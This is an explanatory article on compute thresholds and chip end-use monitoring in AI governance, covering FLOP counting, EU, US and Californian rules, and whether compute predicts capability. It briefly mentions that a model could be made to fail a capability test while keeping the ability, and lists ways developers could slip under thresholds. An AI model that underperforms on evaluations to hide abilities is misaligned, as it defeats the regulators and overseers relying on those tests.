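# Compute thresholds and end-use monitoring in international AI governance

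## What compute thresholds and end-use monitoring are

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialised computer chips, and the most capable systems need a great many of them. Governments have therefore begun to regulate AI by regulating the chips and the amount of calculation they perform. The two most important instruments for rules that must hold across borders are compute thresholds and end-use monitoring. A compute threshold applies extra duties to an AI model, a computing site or a chip once its computing power, or "compute", passes a set number. End-use monitoring checks where AI chips go after sale, who uses them and for what. Compute thresholds are only a few years old, while end-use monitoring is much older and developed in the arms trade.

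### Chips, clusters, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple arithmetic operations at once. Most AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images and AI researchers began using widely around 2010 to 2012. A single chip is far too slow to produce a leading model, so developers link thousands of them with fast networking into a cluster, where they work together on one task. The chips in a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

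An AI model is a very large set of numbers. During training, a computing cluster runs data through the model, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Inference means running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Training takes far more computation than a single inference. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, cite estimates for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Training it took about 3 × 10^23 operations and a single inference about 3 × 10^11, so the training run used about as much computation as a trillion inferences.

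A popular model runs inference constantly, though, and this can use far more compute over the model's lifetime than its training did. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI compute already went to inference. A building full of AI chips therefore doesn't prove that the chips are being used for training.

### A total and a speed

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and it is the unit for the total compute of a training run. FLOP/s, or operations per second, is the unit for the speed of a chip or cluster. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled and the speed to how fast it goes. The total equals speed multiplied by time. A machine that performs 10^15 operations per second completes 8.64 × 10^19 operations in a day (86,400 seconds), which people in the field usually round to 10^20.

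A 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, called for reports on models trained with more than 10^26 total operations and on clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, to complete 10^26 operations. In practice it would take longer, because no cluster sustains its peak speed.

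Specialists also confuse the units. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes compute thresholds as measured in operations per second, but the figures it lists, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26, are total operations. The same mistake would matter in a treaty, because 10^26 read as a speed would be a million times the cluster figure in the American order.

### Models, sites and chips

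*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. Bank regulators, for example, give more scrutiny to American banks with $250 billion or more in assets. A compute threshold can apply to three different objects.

A compute threshold can apply to a model, a computing site or a chip. A training-compute threshold applies to a model and is measured in FLOP. The developer takes on the duties, such as testing the model or notifying a regulator. A cluster threshold applies to a computing site and is measured in FLOP/s. Whoever runs the site must register or report it, and because the threshold concerns capacity, this duty applies before anyone has trained anything there. For a chip, the threshold is a level of performance above which the seller needs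 a licence to export it.

None of these can replace the others. A cluster that runs at 10^19 operations per second falls below the cluster threshold in the American order, yet it could reach 10^26 operations in about 116 days at full speed. A site far above the threshold may only answer chatbot queries. A chip rule doesn't show how many chips one buyer has accumulated. Sastry and colleagues treat the measures as complementary, because a regulator that knows what a cluster consists of can work out whether the cluster can train a model of a given size. Writers on verification disagree about what to track. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves, because finding rogue data centres looks difficult.

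### Compute, capability and risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes compute thresholds, which are easy to mistake for statements about danger, from risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A risk threshold sets how much harm, at what likelihood, is too much. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI equivalent might cap how much a model may raise the odds that a terrorist acquires a biological weapon, but nobody can yet estimate such odds reliably. A capability threshold avoids this problem because it is based on what a model can do in tests, such as whether it can give useful instructions for making the weapon.

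Compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves an imperfect proxy for risk. A dangerous capability does more damage when many malicious people have access to the model or when society is poorly prepared, and a count of operations measures neither factor.

The main argument for using compute anyway is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, while a model can be tested only once it exists and its effects on the public can be observed only after release. A trigger that applies after training is useless for duties about how a company should conduct that training. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute as a first filter, capability as the main trigger for safety measures, and risk to help set the capability threshold. They say compute alone should never determine whether an activity may go ahead. Bommasani and colleagues are more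 skeptical, and say policymakers should use training compute, if at all, as a low-effort initial screen and never on its own.

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the leading developers wrote capability thresholds into their own safety frameworks, while regulators used training compute as a proxy. The terms are still used inconsistently. OpenAI's 2023 framework, for example, used "risk thresholds" for what Koessler and colleagues class as capability thresholds. A government that agrees to a compute threshold has agreed on which models to examine first, without declaring the rest safe.

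### Why regulators reach for compute

AI development needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Of these, only compute is physical equipment that can be kept in a locked building. Data and algorithms can be copied at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. While one company is using a chip, nobody else can use it, and whoever holds the chip can cut off a user by disconnecting it.

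Chips can also be counted, and their speed, memory and communication bandwidth can be measured, while talent has no comparable measures. Pistillo and colleagues point out that because training a leading model costs millions of dollars, a well-placed threshold can exempt small companies and university researchers. At least the largest computing installations are also hard to miss because of their size.

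*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the choke points in the chip supply chain: TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A regulator who wants to know how many new chips exist therefore has to ask only a few manufacturers.

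These advantages apply to large-scale computing. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) advocate the approach in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, but acknowledge that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. A threshold low enough to cover such a small, specialised model would also cover many harmless ones. Heim and his colleagues also warn that close monitoring of computing can leak private data and concentrate power in whoever does the monitoring.

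### End-use monitoring and its three questions

An exporting state grants a licence based on what the buyer says it will do, and uses end-use monitoring to find out whether that was true. The United States began its first programme in 1990, according to *Good Practice Guide on Post-Shipment On-Site Inspections of Military Materiel* (Varisco and Bromley, 2022), which names eleven other states that have since inspected exported arms abroad or made legal provision to do so. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which the Federation of American Scientists also dates to 1990, makes targeted checks on commercial arms sales before and after shipment. According to the U.S. Army's *End use monitoring is the key to success in foreign military sales*, the checks establish the destination, the specific end use and the end users.

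The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) runs a separate programme for arms that one government transfers to another. DSCA's *End Use Monitoring* defines the task as verifying that recipients use, store and dispose of the items as agreed. How closely officials monitor an item depends mainly on its type. For the most sensitive items, they keep a database of serial numbers and check the stock every year.

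AI chips belong to a different legal category, dual-use goods, which have both commercial and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses these goods for the US Commerce Department, notes that relatively few dual-use exports need a licence. Whether an export needs one depends on the item's technical characteristics, the destination, the end use and the end user. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes how a check on these goods works. An analyst uses trade records and intelligence to pick a risky shipment or buyer. Officials arrange the visit with the embassy and the foreign government. An officer then goes to the site and looks for the goods. The analyst records the result, and a supervisor confirms one of three ratings.

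"Favorable" means that the buyer is keeping to the terms. "Unfavorable" means that the officer found signs of a breach, such as diversion to another user or place. "Unverified" means that the officer could not tell, perhaps because the company refused access or could not be found. Of 676 checks in 2022 and 2023 that concerned Russia or Belarus, 38 were unfavorable and 94 were unverified.

Chips are harder to monitor this way because most AI development happens on rented chips that customers reach over a network. The company that holds the hardware is often not the one using it, and the two may be in different countries. An inspector can find every chip in the right rack and still not know who is using them. It is harder still to establish what the chips are used for. The Forum on the Arms Trade argues that monitoring of weapons should establish how recipients use them, not just where they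 end up. An inspector can at least see whether a missile is still there, but a chip looks the same whether it is training a new model or recommending songs.

### Why one country's rules fall short

A trained model is a file that its developer can publish or a thief can copy, and anyone who has the file can run it on a small fraction of the hardware needed to train it. A country that regulates its own developers strictly may still face models trained elsewhere, or the products of those models, such as a computer virus.

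End-use monitoring has to track chips that change hands, sometimes through smugglers, in countries where the exporting state has no police. Its inspectors need permission to enter, and importing states can see the request as an affront to their sovereignty. Exporting states usually seek this permission by contract. Varisco and Bromley reproduce a model clause in which the buyer certifies that the exporter's authorities may verify the use and location of the goods at any time. They suggest softening it where necessary, for instance by having both states agree on the time and place of each visit.

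A government that limits its own AI developers will also want to know that its rivals are doing the same. Sastry and colleagues note that successful arms-control treaties have often depended on the parties' ability to verify compliance.

### How the two instruments fit together

Koopmanschap and Barten find three components in international AI agreements: rules that define the parties' commitments, an institution that enforces them, and technical mechanisms that check compliance. A compute threshold is a rule that identifies which part of the world's computing deserves scrutiny. Monitoring checks whether the parties' declarations about that computing are true, and an authority then has to act on the result.

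Suppose an agreement sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, the figure in the European Union's AI Act, and a developer has registered a cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. Over thirty days the cluster can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. The developer declares one training run for the month, of 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold and uses less than a third of the capacity. Some of the remainder is the ordinary gap between peak and actual speed, and some may be inference for customers. But the remainder is large enough to include a second, undeclared run above the threshold, and ruling that out requires checking what the chips were doing. The calculation would also miss any chips the developer owns but never registered.

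According to Koopmanschap and Barten, monitoring is meant to keep monitored sites from breaking the rules, steer newly made chips into those sites, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. Undeclared chips are a current concern. The research group Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide to the company that owns them.

The people who write the rules choose what the authority does when the evidence is inconclusive. American export officials put a buyer rated "unverified" on a watch list and nominate it for the public Unverified List. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, is much stricter. It requires owners to switch off their chips if its technical body cannot get sufficient assurance that the chips are not being used for prohibited work, and verification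 continues to make sure they stay off.

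## How a compute threshold is measured, set and updated

Developers have to estimate the total number of operations used to build a model, because no instrument displays it. They can base the estimate on the model's design or on the chips that trained it, and regulators have to specify which operations count. For a model near a threshold, the choice of method and of which operations to count can determine whether the law applies.

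### Two ways to count training compute

The design-based estimate needs two quantities: the model's parameters, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the training tokens, which are the words and fragments of words that the model processes during training. In a standard "dense" model every parameter takes part in processing every token, and the formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

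During training, processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Using the error to calculate how to adjust each parameter takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is more than three times the EU threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the US threshold of 10^26.

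The formula leaves out some operations, mainly those that relate the tokens in a passage to one another, which increase with the passage's length. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the formula with a detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations and the detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a small difference for thresholds set in powers of ten.

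Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network. The formula then includes only the parameters active for that token. A model that has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them per token and trains on the same 15 trillion tokens needs 4.5 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold. A dense model of the same size, which uses all its parameters for every token, would need 9 × 10^25.

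The hardware-based estimate ignores the model and looks at the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the speed that chips actually achieve as a share of their theoretical peak. Chips fall short of the peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for earlier steps to finish. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would complete the 3.6 × 10^25 operations in the example in about 64 days. A record of only the number of chips and days is a weak basis for estimating total operations, because the total could vary by a factor of three across the usual range of utilisation.

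The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply both formulas to eight small models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, for a total of 7.5 × 10^22 operations. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, for a total of 1.3 × 10^23. Of the two, only the smaller model exceeds 10^23, the level at which the Commission starts to treat a model as "general-purpose".

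For 23 models whose developers had published enough detail to use both methods, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose requiring developers to report both figures and comparing the geometric mean with the threshold. An annex to the study uses the harmonic mean instead, but for two estimates a factor of 1.4 apart, the choice changes the result by less than 2%. The regulator could also treat a large gap between the figures as a sign that something is missing from one of them.

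They favour the hardware-based figure if a regulator wants only one, because it works for any training technique and reveals less about the model's design. But chip records don't show which technique was used, so they are of little help when the law exempts some techniques. They also don't cover work done by another company's model that the developer paid to use over the internet.

The Commission did not adopt the dual requirement. Providers, the Act's term for companies that put a model on the market, may use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, as long as they document their assumptions. A provider could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 operations when it had used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

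### What goes into the total

The EU threshold applies to "cumulative" compute. The European Commission tells providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues proposed a narrower test, which counts a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's state at that moment. The two approaches treat most of the computation that goes into a model today the same way, but they differ on synthetic data and on models built from other models.

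Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on more specialised material, counts under both. It used to add little to the total. Erben and colleagues estimate that one standard form of fine-tuning added about 1% to the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. But the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 after the main training run. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model from the start of the main run as part of one model's life, so a model that finishes that run at 9 × 10^24 operations can exceed the threshold months later through additional training.

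A different test applies when another company does the fine-tuning. According to the European Commission, that company takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For the 3.6 × 10^25 model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25. A company that can neither learn nor estimate the original total must instead use a third of the legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model in the EU's top category, which can be a stricter test. The Commission accepts that few modifications are large enough yet to meet these thresholds, and describes the rule as forward-looking.

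Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has generated. The Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including the compute for samples the developer discards. Generating the data can take more compute than training on it. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates ten trillion tokens and its developer keeps the best trillion. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so generating all ten trillion tokens takes 8 × 10^24 operations, while training the same model on the trillion tokens the developer keeps takes 2.4 × 10^24.

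The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public text. A developer that publishes its synthetic data can therefore leave the compute used to generate it out of the total. Erben and colleagues would exclude all reusable synthetic data, public or private, because they see it as similar to text bought from an outside supplier. They concede that this is hard to reconcile with the Act, whose preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

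The count includes the compute used to generate material that is useful only to the model in training. One example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and learning from that move took about 10^11, so counting only the learning would miss nearly all of the compute.

Both sources exclude compute from discarded runs. Staff may learn from a failed experiment, but it doesn't contribute to the final model's parameters. The Commission also excludes compute used for safety testing and other evaluations, so developers can run an extra test without moving closer to the regulatory threshold.

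Training compute is harder to count for merged models, which developers make by averaging the parameters of several models or by using existing models as components of a larger one. The Commission includes the compute that trained the parts, so a mixture-of-experts model assembled from ten models of 10^25 operations each would count as 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, 10^25, because combining models seldom adds capability in proportion to the compute behind them. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this by hiding compute in many slightly smaller models, though they had seen no evidence of anyone doing so. If a developer simply averages models that share an ancestor, Erben and colleagues would count the ancestor's compute once and add the compute used to train each branch after it split off.

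In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The Commission doesn't count the compute that trained the teacher toward the student's total. Erben and colleagues wouldn't either, but they would count the compute the teacher uses to produce guidance for that particular student. Under either rule, a student can acquire much of a large model's ability and remain far below the threshold.

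Chips also perform roughly twice as many operations per second each time the precision of the numbers they use is halved, say from 16 bits to 8. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues support this because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at either precision. They see a possible problem with experimental designs that replace most multiplications with very simple one-bit operations. They estimate from energy use that such a design could reduce the factor of 6 in the formula to as little as 0.16. The example model would then be calculated to use about 10^24 operations and fall below the EU threshold, with its size and training data unchanged.

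### The thresholds in law

The EU has two compute thresholds. The Commission's guidelines use the lower one, 10^23 operations, to indicate which models count as general-purpose. It applies only to models that can generate language, or images or video from text. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. The higher threshold, 10^25 operations, is in the AI Act itself and creates a presumption of "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models.

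| Rule and status in December 2026 | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models; duties apply since August 2025 | 10^23 operations plus the ability to generate language, images or video (indicative) | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk; duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | More than 10^25 operations, cumulative | Notification to the Commission, model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
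| US Executive Order 14110, models; revoked January 2025 | More than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government on training, protection of the model and safety tests |
| US Executive Order 14110, clusters; revoked January 2025 | Peak capacity of 10^20 operations per second at one site | Reports on the cluster's existence, location and capacity |
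| California SB 53; in force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning; extra duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | A transparency report at release and incident reports to the state; the larger developers also publish a safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act; signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |

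The EU threshold is a tenth of the next-lowest general threshold, and the duties above it are the heaviest. Developers that release a model openly are exempt from some of the general-purpose duties, but they lose this exemption once the model counts as a systemic risk (European Commission, *General FAQ*). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For newer models, the Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

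The American order also counted operations on whole numbers, so a developer could not have avoided its threshold by switching from decimal to whole-number arithmetic. It set a lower threshold for biological models because of concern that a small, specialised model could help someone design a pathogen. The protein model AlphaFold 2 would have fallen below even that threshold.

None of these laws comes with an agreed technical standard for counting compute. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the Commission had not yet asked Europe's standards bodies for a standard on general-purpose models. In the meantime, the Commission relies on a voluntary code of practice.

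### Cluster thresholds

A training-compute threshold depends on developers to declare their models, while a cluster threshold lets the government identify which sites could train a large one. The American order set its cluster threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a site of that size performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so it reaches 10^26 operations in about 29 days and the EU's threshold of 10^25 in just under three.

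Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 100,000 H100 chips in 16-bit arithmetic. According to Erben and colleagues, the first installation of that size was xAI's cluster in Memphis, completed in July 2024, nine months after President Biden signed the order. The same chips run about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so about 50,000 would be enough. A cluster threshold therefore has to specify the number format as well as the speed.

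A site below the cluster line can reach 10^26 operations if it runs long enough, and training runs for leading models usually last two to four months. At 40% utilisation, about 24,000 H100s, less than a quarter of the reportable size, would reach that total in four months. A government that wants the site register to cover every place where such a model could be trained has to base the cluster line on the longest run it considers plausible. The drawback is a longer register that includes many sites that only serve customers.

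The order applied to machines in a single data centre, so a company could also have stayed below the threshold by spreading its chips over several linked sites. Erben and colleagues see such a register mainly as a way to identify which companies to ask about their training runs, because it shows who owns a large cluster.

### Notifying the regulator and contesting the presumption

Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold or of learning that it will. Because large training runs need planning and reserved chips, the Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before the main run begins and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. The notification includes the estimate to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and the method used. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must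 keep tracking total compute for as long as it develops the model.

Erben and colleagues tried to identify when a developer can be said to know that a training run will pass the threshold. Three to twelve months before training, it knows roughly how many chips it will have but little about the model. Small-scale experiments in the last two to six weeks firm up the design. Under their proposal, the duty arises when the developer commits its chips to the run, from two weeks to a few days before the start. That gives the regulator little time before training but usually some months before the model is finished. The proposal assumes that the run has a clear beginning. If a developer trains a model continuously, Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty should arise when it commits to a programme that will pass the threshold within a set period.

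Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption, which the provider can contest. The provider submits its arguments with the notification and bears the burden of proof. The European Commission will consider evidence that the model does not match the most advanced models, such as benchmark results or forecasts based on smaller versions. It won't accept the argument that safeguards make a capable model safe, because the Act already requires safeguards for such models.

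The duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If it intends to refuse, it first sends the provider a draft decision and gives it a chance to respond. If it accepts, the extra duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The procedure is awkward for a provider that notifies before training, because it has no model to test. Erben and colleagues suggest that the provider could compare the planned design with existing models, but that seems weak evidence for a claim about capabilities nobody has measured yet.

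The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. Without this power, the regime would not cover a distilled or unusually efficient model below the threshold, however capable it was.

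### Changing the number

A fixed compute threshold quickly becomes outdated. According to Erben and colleagues, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, growth in the compute used for the largest models would offset a tenfold increase in the threshold in about a year and a half.

Growth in training compute is a reason to raise the threshold, and so is the regulator's limited staff. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute each year. The right choice depends on the threshold's purpose. If the aim is to catch every model with a given ability, the threshold has to fall, and it will then also cover many older, harmless models. Erben and colleagues think it should instead cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, and they recommended raising the EU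 threshold to 10^26. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 at dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. That range is too wide to be of much use in planning a regulator's workload, but even its low end is above their target of 10 to 20. They say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

The laws differ in who can change the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can amend it by a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects. The American order gave the Secretary of Commerce still more discretion, setting only provisional figures and directing the Secretary to define and regularly update the technical conditions for reporting. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only a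 new law can make them. Bommasani and colleagues had advised California's lawmakers to provide for replacing the metric as well as the value, in case compute stops being useful.

The Commission has the power to act quickly but has been slow to use it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, while work on the other criteria for systemic risk had become a lower priority. By April the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi (2026),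 in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months. The amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed other parts of the Act but, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, rolled back nothing that already applied.

The Commission defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, so that standard rises as the field advances, while the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until it is updated. The longer an update is delayed, the more models will exceed the threshold without being near the frontier. Each of their providers must then either accept the full set of duties or argue for an exemption. The threshold was meant to be a simple filter, but the Commission has to decide each of these cases individually.

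### Fixed, relative and combined thresholds

With a fixed threshold such as 10^25 operations, a developer knows in advance whether the law will apply. A relative threshold moves with the field. Erben and colleagues discuss one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. If that run took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 and the 3.6 × 10^25 model would be exempt. No official has to update such a rule, but developers can't be sure where the threshold will be when they finish training. Leading companies also have a reason to slant their compute figures or choose when to disclose them strategically, since those figures set the threshold for everyone. The rule also doesn't account for efficiency gains. Erben and colleagues therefore prefer a fixed number under regular review. They propose reviews twice a year in their summary, but lean towards continuous assessment by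 a standing expert body in the main text.

Combined thresholds add a condition other than compute. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, began with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Pistillo and colleagues note that in the version the legislature passed, the compute also had to cost more than $100 million. For models made by fine-tuning a covered model, the test was 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. The cost condition would have loosened the rule as compute prices fell, without any amendment. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 69 million H100 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $139 million, so the law would have covered the model, but at $1 an hour the same training run would have been exempt.

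SB 53 uses the developer's revenue instead. Its heavier duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million a year, so a small firm that trains a very large model is exempt from them, even if the model is just as capable as a large company's. Both Californian tests require every condition to be met, so each added condition shrinks the group of models or companies that the duties reach. In the EU, a model can enter the top category through either its compute or a decision of the Commission. This allows the Commission to include efficient models that a compute threshold would miss, but it leaves their developers less certain about whether their models will be included.

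## Whether training compute predicts dangerous capability

A compute threshold is justified if four conditions hold. Models trained with more compute must be better at dangerous tasks, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a pathogen. The threshold must cover most of the dangerous models and few harmless ones. It must alert regulators before a model is released. Other possible triggers, such as test results or a developer's revenue, must work less well or cost more. There is good evidence that a threshold can give early warning. The evidence that compute tracks general ability is fair but weakening, and very little evidence ties compute to dangerous abilities.

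### The dispute in 2024

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, defend compute thresholds by linking training compute to risk through a series of correlations. More training compute lowers a model's loss (its error in predicting data), a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more harm if misused, and its failures have greater consequences because more people rely on it.

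Heim and Koessler accept that each relationship in this chain is imprecise. Loss may fall gradually while an ability appears suddenly, or seems to appear suddenly because the test gives no credit for nearly correct answers. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, although on some of these, performance improved again at still larger scales. Harm also depends on factors other than ability.

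Supporters of compute thresholds defend them mainly on practical grounds. A developer can easily calculate training compute in advance, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model's design. Thresholds are also harder to evade than capability tests. With a given training method, using less compute produces a weaker model, whereas a company could make a model fail a particular test while keeping the ability that the test is meant to measure.

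Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues that training compute does not determine a model's capability. Cohere develops language models itself, and its paper draws on a longer essay by Sara Hooker, who led its research lab. Cleaning the training data, fine-tuning a model to follow instructions and giving it access to tools can improve its capability with little or no extra training compute. Cohere also cites small models that beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Cohere's own Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B (the numbers are billions of parameters). Cohere adds that capability does not determine risk, which also depends on the training data, the developer's safety work and the setting in which people use the model. It fears that developers will game the compute count and that safety staff will neglect harms that are already happening.

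The examples of small models are weaker evidence than they look because they compare only parameters, and training compute also depends on the amount of data. At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, more than the 5.3 × 10^23 needed to train a model with 176 billion parameters on half a trillion tokens. Cohere also thought that no existing model was likely to meet the thresholds then in law. That was plausible for the American threshold of 10^26 but wrong for the European threshold of 10^25, which four models had passed by the end of 2023, according to the data used for the forecasts in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025).

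Much of the dispute is about what a threshold is for. Cohere compares compute thresholds unfavourably with the medical threshold for low birth weight, which has a direct and well-documented link to harm. Heim and Koessler compare them with the pollutant concentrations above which the US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a more thorough ecological risk assessment. A screening threshold like this only has to be good enough to decide what to examine more closely. Cohere recommends thresholds that change over time, additional criteria and clearer rules for counting compute, and Heim and Koessler are open to all three. They still disagree about how closely compute tracks dangerous capability, which is an empirical question.

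### Compute and test scores

Many developers do not publish how much compute they use, so when Epoch AI compiled a list of models above 10^25 operations, it estimated some totals from scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, Epoch fitted a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute was known, and read the unknown totals off the curves. To check the method, it left out known models in turn and estimated their compute from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. The examples Epoch lists run from 7.2 × 10^23 to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a more than fiftyfold spread that is much larger than the typical error, so compute and scores clearly rose together.

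Even with a correlation of that strength, some models fall on the wrong side of a threshold. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold, but scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25. A mid-sized Llama 3 model was trained with 6.3 × 10^24 and scored like one trained with 2 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model trained with 4.6 times as much compute.

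The check also makes the relationship look stronger than it is, because Epoch drew its curves only from models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. Epoch did not apply the method to "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores may relate to training compute differently. For some models on the list, such as Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, Epoch derived the compute figures from the models' scores, so using those figures to show that compute predicts scores would be circular.

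The benchmarks mostly measure general knowledge and reasoning, and a high score doesn't show that a model can attack a computer network. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compared models' hacking ability in October 2026, but it ranked them by date rather than compute. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users.

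If a threshold covers the first model with an ability like this, authorities may have about half a year before anyone can download a comparable model. But the comparison does not show how much compute the later model needed, the most important figure for a regulator choosing a threshold.

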